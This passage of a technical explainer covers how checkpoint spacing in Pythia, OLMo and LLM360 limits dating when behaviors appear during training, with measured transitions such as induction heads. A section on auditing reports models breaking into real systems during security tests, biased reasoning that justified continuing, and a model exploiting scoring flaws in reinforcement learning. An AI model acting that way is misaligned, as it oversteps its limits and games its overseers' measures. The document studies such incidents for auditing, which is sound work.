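# Checkpoint spacing and how precisely it can date behavioral transitions in language-model training

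## What does it mean to date a behavior from saved checkpoints?

A language model is a program that predicts text, and it gains its abilities during a training run that can last weeks or months. Dating a behavior means working out when in that run the model first showed it. Developers log some figures during training, such as the model's average prediction error, but they can't log a behavior that nobody has yet thought to test for. They also save copies of the model during the run, called checkpoints. An investigator can test each checkpoint for the behavior, even with a test invented long after training ended. The result is an interval between a checkpoint that lacks the behavior and a later one that shows it, and the length of that interval depends on how often the developer saved.

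### Steps, tokens and saved copies

A model's behavior depends on its weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Training starts with random weights and changes them in steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts it, and nudges every weight in a direction that should improve the prediction. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers can measure progress through a run by the number of steps completed or the number of tokens seen.

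Training steps are easy to convert to tokens for Pythia, a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI built for studying training. Every model in the family used batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023, *Pythia*), so one step is 1,024 × 2,048 = 2,097,152 tokens. A thousand steps come to about 2.1 billion tokens, and the whole run of 143,000 steps to about 300 billion. This rate holds only for Pythia's batch size. Amber, a model from the open project LLM360, trained on batches of 2,240 sequences, so a thousand of its steps cover more than twice as much text.

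All of this describes pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which the model learns from general text. Post-training follows and shapes how the model responds to people. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software rewards attempts that score well. Developers save checkpoints in both stages, often to recover from faults rather than to date behaviors. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *LLM360*, call checkpoints crucial for fault recovery and list later research as a further use. A team that needs checkpoints only to recover from hardware crashes can delete each one after saving a newer one.

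A checkpoint can contain only the model's weights or the full training state. The weights are enough to run and test the model, but resuming training also requires the optimizer's state. The optimizer is the part of the software that decides how far to move each weight, and it usually keeps running averages of recent adjustments. A faithful restart also needs the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator. According to Inkawhich (2018) in *Saving and Loading Models*, a guide to the PyTorch software library, a checkpoint that can resume training is often two to three times the size of the weights alone.

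Checkpoints that include the optimizer state are larger, but they let researchers resume a run with changed training data and measure the effect. Biderman and colleagues took Pythia checkpoints from 21 billion tokens before the end of training, along with the optimizer state, and repeated the last 7% of the run on the same text with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced measured gender bias. With weights only, they could have tested the models at that point but could not have continued the original run from it.

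### Onset, bracket and width

The onset of a behavior is the step at which it first passes a stated threshold on a stated test. Researchers choose different thresholds and tests. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, use a single prompt and date the onset to the first step at which the model's most likely next token is correct. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which looks for word categories in a model's weights, counts a checkpoint as the onset only if the measurement passes there and at the next two checkpoints, to guard against a lucky pass.

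In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) first set the threshold at half the highest score each run reached. One anomalous score late in a Pythia run broke this rule by shifting the threshold for all earlier checkpoints, so Howe switched to a fixed score. Auditors have the same reason to set an absolute threshold in advance.

Suppose, then, that an auditor sets the threshold at 50% accuracy and has two checkpoints of some invented model. The copy from step 2,000 scores 0% and the copy from step 3,000 scores 60%. If the scores are exact and the behavior stays once it has arrived, the onset lies somewhere after step 2,000 and no later than step 3,000. That interval, from the last checkpoint without the behavior to the first one with it, is the bracket. It is 1,000 steps long, and three quite different histories fit it:

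| What happened | Accuracy reaches 50% at | Length of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| A jump from 0% to 60% between steps 2,400 and 2,410 | step 2,409 | 10 steps |
| A steady climb from step 2,000 that levels off at 60% at step 3,000 | step 2,834 | 1,000 steps |
| The same climb, continuing to 90% at step 3,500 | step 2,834 | 1,500 steps |

The last column is the width of the transition, the number of steps (or tokens) from start to finish. The two scores are consistent with a width of either 10 or 1,500 steps. Adding questions to the test would not help, because the missing information is about steps at which nobody saved a checkpoint.

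Baherwani and colleagues reduce each bracket to its midpoint, which here is step 2,500 and can be wrong by up to 500 steps in either direction. The midpoint is convenient for averaging over many runs, as they do, but an auditor explaining a single run should keep both ends of the bracket.

Dating a behavior this way depends heavily on the condition that the behavior stays once it has arrived. Baherwani and colleagues assume this, and report that it held in their tests. The assumption lets them search by halving. They test a checkpoint in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the onset, and repeat, which takes about eight tests instead of 154. Other behaviors in the same model family have not lasted. Howe found that the smallest Pythia model he tested, with 70 million weights, learned to continue repeated sequences and later partly lost the ability. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability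 Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that the 410-million-weight model reached 28% on a logical-deduction test at step 100,000 and then dropped to 4%. With behaviors like these, a model that scores 0% at step 2,000 may have passed at step 1,400 and then lost the ability, and a search by halving can date the second arrival instead of the first.

### Three tasks of rising difficulty

The easiest thing to establish from checkpoints is whether a behavior began before or after a given point in training. This requires only one checkpoint, saved at that point, provided the behavior doesn't lapse after it begins. Biderman and colleagues report roughly this kind of finding in Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion weights. After step 65,000, 45% of the way through training, accuracy on a task begins to correlate with how often the relevant terms occurred in the training text. Earlier checkpoints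 show no such correlation. They call this a phase change. The contrast between earlier and later checkpoints supports the order of events, but it would look the same if the correlation had built up over many thousands of steps.

Bounding when a behavior began takes two checkpoints, one from before the onset and one from after, and the bounds are tighter when the checkpoints are closer together. Howe tested five sets of Pythia checkpoints for induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text. At step 512 (1.07 billion tokens), the models predicted repeated sequences hardly any better than new ones. At the next checkpoint, step 1,000 (about 2.1 billion tokens), the ability was fully present. These checkpoints are only 488 steps apart in a run of 143,000, but they don't show whether the change took 400 steps or 40.

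The width of a transition is harder to measure because its start and end are both uncertain. If checkpoints are *d* steps apart and the transition takes *w* steps, the last checkpoint before the rise can come up to *d* steps before it starts, and the first checkpoint after the rise can come up to *d* steps after it ends. The span *S* between those two checkpoints therefore lies between *w* and *w* + 2*d*, so a measured span of *S* implies a true width between *S* − 2*d* and *S*. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, a transition of 5,000 steps might show up as a span of 6,000, and the auditor could conclude only that it took between 4,000 and 6,000 steps. A transition of 200 steps would show up as a span of 1,000 or 2,000, which would give the auditor only an upper limit on its width.

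Widely spaced checkpoints are less of a problem for slow changes. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* tracks the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model on the same logical-deduction test. The model scored 0% through step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. The middle score falls partway through the rise, which suggests that the rise was spread over tens of thousands of steps. The date of onset, however, depends on the threshold chosen. A threshold of 20% puts it before step 50,000, and a threshold of 40% probably puts it after.

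### Why an auditor wants a date

In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published a list of questions that outside investigators should answer after an AI agent seriously misbehaves. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, two of them are whether the behavior traces back to specific reinforcement-learning runs and whether it emerged suddenly. To answer these, investigators need to know when in training the behavior began (its onset) and how much training the change took (its width). Suddenness matters because it determines how much reassurance earlier tests could have given. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, notes of sharp transitions in general that if a little more training can bring in a new capability, clean results from intermediate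 checkpoints offer limited assurance about the finished model.

The most obvious use of a date is to narrow the list of possible causes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in which the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, but says it may have started earlier. Releases are very coarse checkpoints. The cause turned out to be a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI found it by comparing how that reward scored answers with and without the creatures, then tracked the rate of mentions over training to see how the habit spread to ordinary answers. The date was therefore one of several pieces of evidence. Because OpenAI found the cause after GPT-5.5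 had started training, that model had the same habit.

In pretraining, an auditor can match a bracket to the training text it covers. Biderman and colleagues published the tools to reconstruct every Pythia batch, so anyone can search the 1,024,000 sequences in a 1,000-step bracket. The search may still find nothing, because the bracket marks when the behavior became visible, and the changes that led to it can begin earlier. In the Pythia models that Howe tested, an internal component that induction depends on had already risen to about ten times its starting level at 1.07 billion tokens, when the behavior was still absent. An auditor who read only the batches inside the bracket would miss whatever had produced that component.

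Outsiders can also use dates to check a developer's account. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's report on its own models. Reviewers who have only a report can judge whether its argument is coherent, but they cannot repeat its measurements. With saved checkpoints, they could repeat those measurements and also measure behaviors that the developer overlooked at the time.

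Anthropic used checkpoints this way in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which examines cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. One failing it identified was biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing. Anthropic had not been tracking this closely, so it built a new test of 12 simulated scenarios and ran each five times per model. It tested released models going back to Claude 4, along with checkpoints from early, midway and late in the reinforcement learning of two recent models. On a scale where 10 is worst, Claude Opus 5 averaged about 4.4 early on and 1.7 late. These three checkpoints are enough to establish that whatever produced the habit in that model was at work before reinforcement learning had gone far. An outsider with access to the same checkpoints could rerun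 the test or write a stricter one.

The remaining reason is practical, since a developer who finds a fault needs to know which earlier versions share it. Intermediate checkpoints are sometimes used, and one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. If the run is still going, the developer can also return to an earlier checkpoint. In February 2026 Anthropic saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to exploit flaws in its scoring during reinforcement learning, and rewound three days of training, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese news report. It is prudent to restart from the early end of the bracket, using a checkpoint that passed as clean and holds the full training state. The developer then loses any good training between that checkpoint and the true onset, and has to pay to repeat it.

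## How did Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 space their checkpoints?

Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 are open projects that publish checkpoints from the middle of a training run, which few developers do. Later in training, most of their models have a public checkpoint every 2 to 12 billion tokens. The spacing differs far more at the start. Pythia's first checkpoint after initialization (the random starting weights, at step 0) comes after one step, or 2.1 million tokens, while the first for OLMo 2 1B comes after 21 billion tokens.

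The table covers the main pretraining stage of each model. M and B stand for million and billion. The number before the B in a model's name is its approximate number of weights, so OLMo 2 7B has about 7 billion. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Model | Steps | Tokens per step | Checkpoints | First after initialization | Later gap in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, every size | 143,000 | 2.1M | 154 | step 1 (2.1M tokens) | 2.1B |
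| OLMo, first release | — | about 4M | — | step 1,000 (about 4B) | about 4B |
| OLMo 2 1B | — | 2.1M | — | step 10,000 (21B) | 21B, at least to step 30,000 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 928,646 | 4.2M | about 930 | step 150 (0.6B) | 4.2B, with seven gaps of 8.4B |
| Olmo 3 7B | 1,413,814 | 4.2M | about 1,400 if none is missing | step 1,000 (4.2B) | 4.2B |
| Olmo 3 32B | 656,000 | 8.4M | about 660 if none is missing | step 1,000 (8.4B) | 8.4B |
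| Amber (LLM360) | about 274,000 | 4.6M | 360 | about step 760 (3.5B) | 3.5B |
| Crystal (LLM360) | — | — | 143 | — | 9.8B on average |
| K2-65B (LLM360), saved | 311,000 to 335,000 | 4.2M | 360 | about step 900 (3.6B to 3.9B) | 3.6B to 3.9B |
| K2-65B (LLM360), released | as above | 4.2M | 120 | — | 11B to 12B if evenly spread |
| K2-V2 (LLM360) | 1,250,000 | 9.8M | — | — | — |
| Apertus | — | — | — | — | about 210B |

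The table includes Apertus, an open model family from Switzerland, for contrast. Its checkpoints are about 210 billion tokens apart, while Pythia's entire training run was 300 billion tokens.

### Pythia

Biderman and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints of each Pythia model: one at step 0, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and 143 at every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. The spacing is therefore logarithmic from step 1 to step 512 and even from step 1,000 onward.

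Pythia's spacing changes gradually from doubling to even intervals. Step 1,000 is nearly double step 512, and step 2,000 is double step 1,000, so the doubling roughly continues to step 2,000. After that, checkpoints stay 1,000 steps apart, and each interval adds a smaller proportion to the training already done. The interval from step 2,000 to step 3,000 adds 50%, and the one from step 142,000 to step 143,000 adds 0.7%. Amber's first checkpoint comes at 3.5 billion tokens, by which point a Pythia model has eleven, not counting the one at initialization.

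The first public version of Pythia lacked the early checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues added them when they retrained the whole suite, and the new models replaced the old ones around the start of April 2023. They say they added the checkpoints so that researchers could study training dynamics and emergent behaviors early in the run and easily access the random initial weights. These early checkpoints are the only part of any schedule in the table that a team says it designed for studying when behaviors appear.

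The retraining also cut the batch size of three models (160M, 410M and 1.4B) from 4 million tokens to 2 million. The old version is still available under a separate label, so an auditor comparing dates with an early Pythia study should check which version the study used.

Biderman and colleagues don't explain why they chose an interval of 1,000 steps for the rest of the run. They do compare the resulting total of 154 checkpoints with other model families, counting the model with the fewest checkpoints in each. GPT-Neo had 30, BLOOM had 8 and OPT had 2.

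All 154 checkpoints are public for each of the 16 models in the original suite. The suite has eight model sizes, each trained once on the full text collection and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* adds 45 runs with the same checkpoint schedule, using nine new seeds for each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its initial weights and the order of its data. An auditor can therefore compare the same step across sizes and repeated runs without correcting for different saving schedules.

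### OLMo

Ai2 released the first OLMo models with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or about 4 billion tokens. Its later models mostly keep that interval, though Ai2 does not treat it as a rule. The clearest evidence of this is an exchange about OLMo 2 7B on Hugging Face, the website where all three projects publish their models. Each checkpoint there is a revision, a labeled version of the model's files, and anyone can list the labels.

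A user who did so, Neelectric, reported in *Stage clarifications* that most of the revisions were 1,000 steps apart. Six were not at multiples of 1,000 (steps 150, 600, 700, 850, 900 and 2,150), and seven multiples of 1,000 seemed to be missing (steps 100,000, 174,000, 317,000, 536,000, 605,000, 632,000 and 672,000). Neelectric described the script behind this list as very rough, so the exact steps need checking, but Ai2's Aman Rangapur didn't dispute them in his reply. He wrote that Ai2 generally releases checkpoints at key milestones or after certain amounts of progress, and that no strict rule requires intervals of 1,000 steps.

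The reply doesn't say which milestone step 850 or step 2,150 might mark. These checkpoints look more like by-products of stopping and restarting the run, although that is a guess. They are still useful because the one at step 150 comes after only 0.6 billion tokens, earlier than the first checkpoint of any other model in the table except Pythia. The missing steps make dating less precise in places. If a behavior appeared near step 100,000, the tightest available bracket would run from step 99,000 to step 101,000, or 8.4 billion tokens, twice the usual length.

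The token counts in the labels are also too coarse for careful dating. Steps 850 and 900 are both labeled "4B". At about 4.2 million tokens per step, step 2,000 comes after 8.4 billion tokens, but it is labeled "9B", apparently because Ai2 rounds up to the next billion. Multiplying the step number by the batch size in tokens is safer.

OLMo 2 1B has much wider gaps. Ai2 later reran the start of its training, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000. The rerun's download page, *OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training*, lists the steps for which both runs have a checkpoint: 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000. Any official checkpoint at another multiple of 1,000 in that stretch would also be on the list. The official gap was therefore 10,000 steps, or 21 billion tokens, which is ten times Pythia's later gap in both steps and tokens. Ai2 doesn't say whether it once had finer checkpoints and deleted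 them. If it did, they were presumably gone by the time of the rerun, since uploading old files is easier than training again.

Olmo 3 trains in three stages, and the step count restarts at each one. Ai2 therefore puts the stage in the label:

- `stage1-stepXXX` is the main pretraining stage.
- `stage2-stepXXX` is midtraining, a much shorter stage on selected material with a lot of math and code. The 32B model has two parallel midtraining runs, and its labels take the form `stage2-ingredientY-stepXXX`.
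- `stage3-stepXXX` is a final stage that teaches the model to handle long documents.

If an auditor records only "step 10,000", the label could refer to any of three models. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B* and *Olmo 3 1125 32B* describe the checkpoint naming scheme, but they don't state the interval between checkpoints or give a reason for it.

Studies that used the checkpoints help show how far apart they are. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 first-stage checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, starting with steps 0, 1,000 and 2,000 and including steps 1,410,000, 1,411,000, 1,412,000 and 1,413,000 near the end. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) used steps 119,000 and 954,000 of the same model and steps 1,000, 238,000 and 477,000 of the 32B model.

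Both runs have checkpoints partway through at odd multiples of 1,000 steps, which suggests an interval of 1,000 steps. However, neither study lists every revision, and the example of OLMo 2 7B shows that some may be missing. An auditor can check by running a few lines of code, provided by Ai2 on both model pages, to list all the revisions.

The same number of steps covers twice as many tokens for the 32B model as for the 7B model. Rubin and colleagues place both step 2,000 of the 7B model and step 1,000 of the 32B model at about 8.4 billion tokens. At 8.4 million tokens per step, the 32B model's 656,000 steps come to 5.5 trillion tokens, which matches the figure Ai2 gives for its main stage.

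One of the 7B checkpoints, step 476,838, doesn't fit the regular spacing. At 4,194,304 tokens per step, it is the first step at which the model has seen more than 2 trillion tokens. Ai2 ran some midtraining experiments from a checkpoint at 2 trillion tokens while the main stage was still going, and it probably saved this extra checkpoint for them. That would make it a milestone in Rangapur's sense, chosen for the convenience of another experiment.

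Neither Olmo 3 model has a known checkpoint between step 0 and step 1,000, and this gap has limited at least one study of the 7B model. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues measured when models begin to prefer correct word forms, such as "I love books" over "I love book". In Pythia, the preference starts to grow before about 100 million tokens, which would be around step 24 of Olmo 3 7B. They report that Olmo 3 has no released checkpoints near that point, so they could follow only the later part of the change.

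In the later stages, a thousand steps can cover a different amount of text than in the main stage. Midtraining of the 7B model covers 100 billion tokens in a little under 48,000 steps, or about 2.1 million tokens per step, half the main stage's rate. The long-document stage covers 50 billion tokens in 11,921 steps, or about 4.2 million per step, the same rate as the main stage. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues used checkpoints at steps 47,600 and 11,900 in these two stages, so Ai2 also saved at some steps here that are not multiples of 1,000.

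Some OLMo models also contain a jump that no checkpoint schedule could divide. For OLMo 2 7B, Ai2 started three midtraining runs from the same checkpoint and then merged the resulting models by averaging their weights, a technique called model souping. For Olmo 3 32B, it merged two midtraining runs before the long-document stage and then merged four checkpoints to make the final model. If a behavior appears in a merged model but in none of its parents, the auditor knows that the merge produced it. There is no batch of text or intermediate training step to find, because no training happens during a merge.

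### LLM360

For Amber, LLM360's first model, Liu, Qiao and colleagues shuffled about 1.26 trillion tokens of text, divided them into 360 equal chunks and released one checkpoint per chunk. A chunk holds about 3.5 billion tokens, so at 4,587,520 tokens per batch, the checkpoints are about 762 steps apart.

In *Inquiry on Open-Sourcing Model Checkpoints*, a discussion on Amber's download page, a member of the LLM360 team confirms that Amber's checkpoints are evenly spaced in both steps and tokens. Each published data file corresponds to one checkpoint, so someone who has narrowed a transition to the interval between two Amber checkpoints can open the matching file and read what the model trained on in that interval. Pythia users have to reconstruct the batches with EleutherAI's tools.

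Liu, Qiao and colleagues write that the name LLM360 refers to openness "from all angles" and to the 360 data points (checkpoints, data chunks and evaluation results) that the project releases for many of its models. They say that keeping checkpoints helps with recovering from faults, trying different data or training settings from partway through a run, and reproducing rare failures. None of this explains why the gap should be 3.5 billion tokens. That figure is the result of dividing Amber's training text by 360, so a longer run divided the same way would have wider gaps.

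Crystal, released alongside Amber as CrystalCoder, has 143 checkpoints over 1.4 trillion tokens. The average gap is 9.8 billion tokens, nearly three times Amber's. The checkpoints may not be evenly spaced, so the average is not a reliable measure of the gap between any two consecutive checkpoints.

K2-65B, a much larger model, is the best documented case of a team saving more checkpoints than it released. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a main stage in 360 chunks and a shorter stage on long documents in 20 chunks. The team saved a checkpoint after every chunk, 380 in all, but uploaded only 120 from the main stage and all 20 from the second, because each checkpoint takes up more than 100 gigabytes and they were short of storage. The paper's introduction lists all the saved checkpoints among the released materials. The missing 240 come up only in a footnote, which says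 that 120 have been uploaded "so far".

The team also reports saving often to limit the work lost when a processor failed. The run used 480 processors working in lockstep, so if any one failed, the whole job had to restart from the latest checkpoint. Recovery alone did not require keeping older checkpoints, however.

The gap between K2-65B's saved checkpoints depends on which token count for the main stage is right. The paper gives 1.4 trillion tokens, or 3.9 billion per checkpoint. The data sources listed on the model's download page, LLM360's *K2*, add up to 1.3 trillion, or 3.6 billion per checkpoint. The lower count seems more likely, because adding the second stage's 69 billion tokens to it gives a total that rounds to 1.4 trillion. Either way, the gap was about the same as Amber's.

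The spacing of the released checkpoints is less clear. Liu, Tan and colleagues describe the 120 uploaded checkpoints as evenly distributed, which would mean every third one, or a gap of 11 to 12 billion tokens. But the download page links to every checkpoint from 351 through 360, which doesn't fit that pattern. LLM360 may have uploaded more since the paper, or the original selection may have been less even than described. If the paper's description is right, the interval to which outsiders can date a transition is typically three times as long as the one LLM360's own staff could obtain, provided the staff still have the other 240 checkpoints.

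Outside researchers may have more checkpoints to work with around K2-65B's two severe loss spikes, when its prediction error rose sharply and stayed high. According to LLM360, the first spike began after checkpoint 160 and lasted about 34 checkpoints, and the team then restarted training from checkpoint 160. The second began after checkpoint 186 of the new run and lasted about 8 checkpoints. LLM360 separately published checkpoints from the abandoned attempts, each with its normal counterpart from the run that continued. Those counterparts may fill some of the gaps in the main release.

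Because of the spikes, a number such as "checkpoint 170" can also refer to two different models. Only the one from the continued run was trained further into the finished K2-65B, so a behavior found only in the other is not evidence of when the finished model acquired it.

Numbering can cause a smaller error in matching checkpoints to text. In *Stage 2 Dataset Table Looks Incorrect, Copied from K2-Chat*, a comment on the published K2 data, a user points out that the main-stage data files are labeled only up to 359, while the checkpoints go up to 360. The files are probably numbered from zero. If so, the text between checkpoints 99 and 100 is in file 99, and an auditor who opened file 100 would read text that the model had not yet seen at checkpoint 100.

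The spacing between released checkpoints is unconfirmed for K2-V2, LLM360's newer model with 70 billion weights. *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025) reports a main stage of 1.25 million steps with 9.8 million tokens each, 12.25 trillion in total, and describes the full training history as released. LLM360's download page, also titled *K2-V2*, lists only "multiple checkpoints" from the main stage and from each of four midtraining stages, without their number, their interval or a reason for the selection.

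Each K2-V2 checkpoint label combines a stage name (`base`, or `mid_1` to `mid_4`) with a number. The page gives only one example of an intermediate checkpoint, `base_0720000`. If the number is a training step, that checkpoint comes after about 7.1 trillion tokens, 58% of the way through the main stage. One label is not enough to determine the spacing between checkpoints, but K2-V2's batches are so large that even checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps would be 9.8 billion tokens apart.

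K2-V2's list of revisions would show how far apart its released checkpoints are, as Olmo 3's would. Pythia and OLMo store their checkpoints as branches, while LLM360 describes those of K2-V2 as tagged releases. Hugging Face lists branches and tags separately, so a script written for OLMo could miss every intermediate checkpoint of K2-V2. Even a complete list would cover only what LLM360 has published, so an auditor would have to ask the K2 Team what else it saved and whether it still exists.

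## How long do the known transitions in pretraining take?

The fastest well-documented transitions in pretraining take at most about a billion tokens, and the slowest changes are still under way when training ends. Most of the published durations are upper limits, because researchers could only test saved checkpoints.

Some published ranges measure how far apart different models' transitions are, rather than how long each transition takes. If one model acquires an ability after 100 million tokens and another after 2 billion, the two dates are 1.9 billion tokens apart, but each model could have made the change within a few million tokens. Researchers have studied the formation of induction heads more closely than most transitions, and reports on it contain ranges of this kind.

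### Induction heads

Pythia, OLMo and the LLM360 models are all transformers, which use components called attention heads to carry information between tokens. At each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it, and draws most of its information from the tokens with the most weight. An induction head is an attention head that helps the model continue a repeated sequence. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text and "Harry" appears again later, the head makes "Potter" more likely as the next token.

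Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, and *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025) describe the mechanism in similar terms:

1. In an earlier layer of the model, a different head copies information about each token to the next position. The position of "Potter" then holds a record that "Harry" came just before it.
2. At the second "Harry", the induction head matches the current token against these records and puts its weight on "Potter".
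3. The head raises the probability of "Potter" in the model's output.

Because one head has to build on the work of another, a model normally needs at least two layers to form induction heads.

Researchers detect these heads with the prefix-matching score. They generate a sequence of *n* random tokens, usually 50, and feed it to the model twice in a row. For each token in the second copy, they record how much weight the head gives to the token that followed it the first time. The score is the average of these weights:

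score = (1/*n*) × Σ *a*(*i*, *i* − *n* + 1), summed over positions *i* = *n* + 1 to 2*n*

Here *a*(*i*, *j*) is the weight the head gives to position *j* when the model is at position *i*. With *n* = 50, the second copy starts at position 51, and the formula uses the weight from there to position 2, the token after the first occurrence. A perfect induction head would score 1, and a head that spread its weight evenly over all the text so far would score about 0.014. The tokens are random, so a model can't score well by having memorized the sequence.

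In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) summarize a 2022 report by Olsson and colleagues as saying that induction heads form at 1 billion to 3 billion tokens. They contrast this with the range of 64 million to 2 billion tokens in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025). Both ranges describe when the heads form, so an auditor can't calculate how long the transition takes by subtracting one end from the other.

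The wider range combines very different models. Aoyama and Wilcox trained small models with the GPT-2 design and saved checkpoints at each doubling from 500,000 to 256 million tokens, then every 500 million tokens up to 10 billion. They dated the heads to the first checkpoint whose prefix-matching score passed a set threshold. By this measure, the heads appeared at about 64 million tokens in their own models and 2 billion in Pythia.

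Batch size probably explains much of the difference. Aoyama and colleagues later tried, among other settings, batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 16,384 tokens per step. At that batch size, a model takes about 3,900 steps to see 64 million tokens. Pythia, with much larger batches, sees 2.1 billion tokens in 1,000 steps. The small models can therefore reach the transition after fewer tokens than Pythia but more steps.

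The Pythia checkpoints that Howe tested give the clearest limit on how long the transition took. The whole rise falls between steps 512 and 1,000, so it took at most 488 steps, or 1.0 billion tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox's date of 2 billion tokens refers to the same checkpoint, step 1,000, with the token count rounded down. In their own models, the threshold was crossed between the checkpoints at 32 million and 64 million tokens, which limits when the transition began but not how long it took.

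The steepness of the rise depends on the training text, so Pythia's limit may not apply to other models. Aoyama and colleagues trained models for 1 billion tokens and saved 30 checkpoints of each. Apart from two very early ones, these were 1 million tokens apart at first, then 10 million, then 100 million. They fitted straight segments to the prefix-matching score and took the first bend as the onset and the slope after it as a measure of steepness.

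When more of the training passages contained repeated pairs of tokens, the rise was steeper, but the onset did not change significantly. Shortening the context, the amount of text the model sees at once, made the rise later and flatter. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed. Changing the batch size moved the onset but had no clear effect on the slope.

Harder forms of copying can take much longer to appear. Lv and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens. Their test presents 50 sequences of random tokens, about 18 tokens each, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them. The model has to supply the next 6. Accuracy stayed low until 10 billion tokens and surged at 15 billion. A standard measure of how much the model benefits from earlier text had leveled off at about 1.85 billion tokens, so an auditor using only that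 measure would have dated the transition for this task far too early.

The surge between 10 billion and 15 billion tokens lasts roughly 10,000 steps. In two further runs, Lv and colleagues halved and doubled the batch size, and the ability still appeared after about 38,000 steps, so the number of tokens needed also halved or doubled. By contrast, Aoyama and colleagues found that larger batches reduce the number of steps before the prefix-matching score rises, and they fitted a formula that predicts the onset from batch size and context length. In both cases, a date or width in tokens doesn't carry over directly to a model trained with a different batch size.

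### Subject-verb agreement

A model has learned subject-verb agreement if it prefers "the keys are" to "the keys is". Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, tested this at many points in training with BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail. They kept only the pairs whose two sentences differ by a single token, where guessing would score 50%.

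In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, accuracy rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion, then stayed stable until the end of training. Bayazit and colleagues seem to count 2 million tokens per step, since they put the end of the run at 286 billion tokens. If so, 128 million and 4 billion tokens correspond to steps 64 and 2,000.

Pythia's early checkpoints are close enough together, relative to this transition's length, to put a lower limit on that length as well. The checkpoints after step 64 are at steps 128, 256, 512, 1,000 and 2,000. If accuracy was still flat at step 64 and first reached its final level at step 2,000, the rise started between steps 64 and 128 and ended between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so it took between 872 and 1,936 steps, or 1.8 billion to 4.1 billion tokens. This assumes that the researchers tested every released checkpoint in this stretch.

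Bayazit and colleagues also see a smaller bend in the rise at 1 billion tokens. They think this is where the model learned some of the easier cases, such as irregular plurals ("the women are"). By 4 billion tokens, it had learned harder cases, in which a clause with a misleading noun separates the subject from the verb.

In the 1-billion-weight OLMo model, agreement accuracy improved in stages. It had already risen by the first selected checkpoint, at 2 billion tokens, so the start of the improvement is unknown. It changed again at 4 billion and mostly leveled off near 33 billion. The whole change took at most about 33 billion tokens, but most of the improvement may have come in the first few billion. The selected checkpoints at 4 billion and 33 billion are too far apart to date the last stage.

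The same researchers tested a BLOOM model of about the same size on agreement in several languages. Accuracy jumped at 6 billion tokens on every part of the test, though the size of the jump varied by language, and leveled off by 55 billion. Their checkpoint from before the jump was at 550 million tokens, so the jump took at most about 5.5 billion tokens. BLOOM's sparse checkpoints make it hard to tighten this bound.

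The roughly eightfold difference between OLMo's 33 billion tokens and Pythia's 4 billion is not a reliable comparison of how fast the two models learn agreement. The OLMo figure includes a late, small adjustment and its start is unknown, and the two models were trained on different text.

### The dip in indirect object identification

Some transitions temporarily make a model worse. Researchers have found one in indirect object identification, a test of whether a model can identify the recipient of an action. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. The test compares only the probabilities of the two names and counts an answer as correct if the right name is more likely, so guessing would score 50%.

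Early in training, many models score well below that because they prefer the repeated name. *Detection Without Suppression*, a workshop abstract, reports this dip in 15 training runs. The runs cover two model families, three sizes and nine variants that change the seed, the data or the initial weights.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, give the details for the released Pythia models. They call the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy the floor:

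| Pythia model | Floor | Accuracy at the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | step 2,000 | 31.7% |
| 410M | step 2,000 | 29.3% |
| 1B | step 1,000 | 36.3% |

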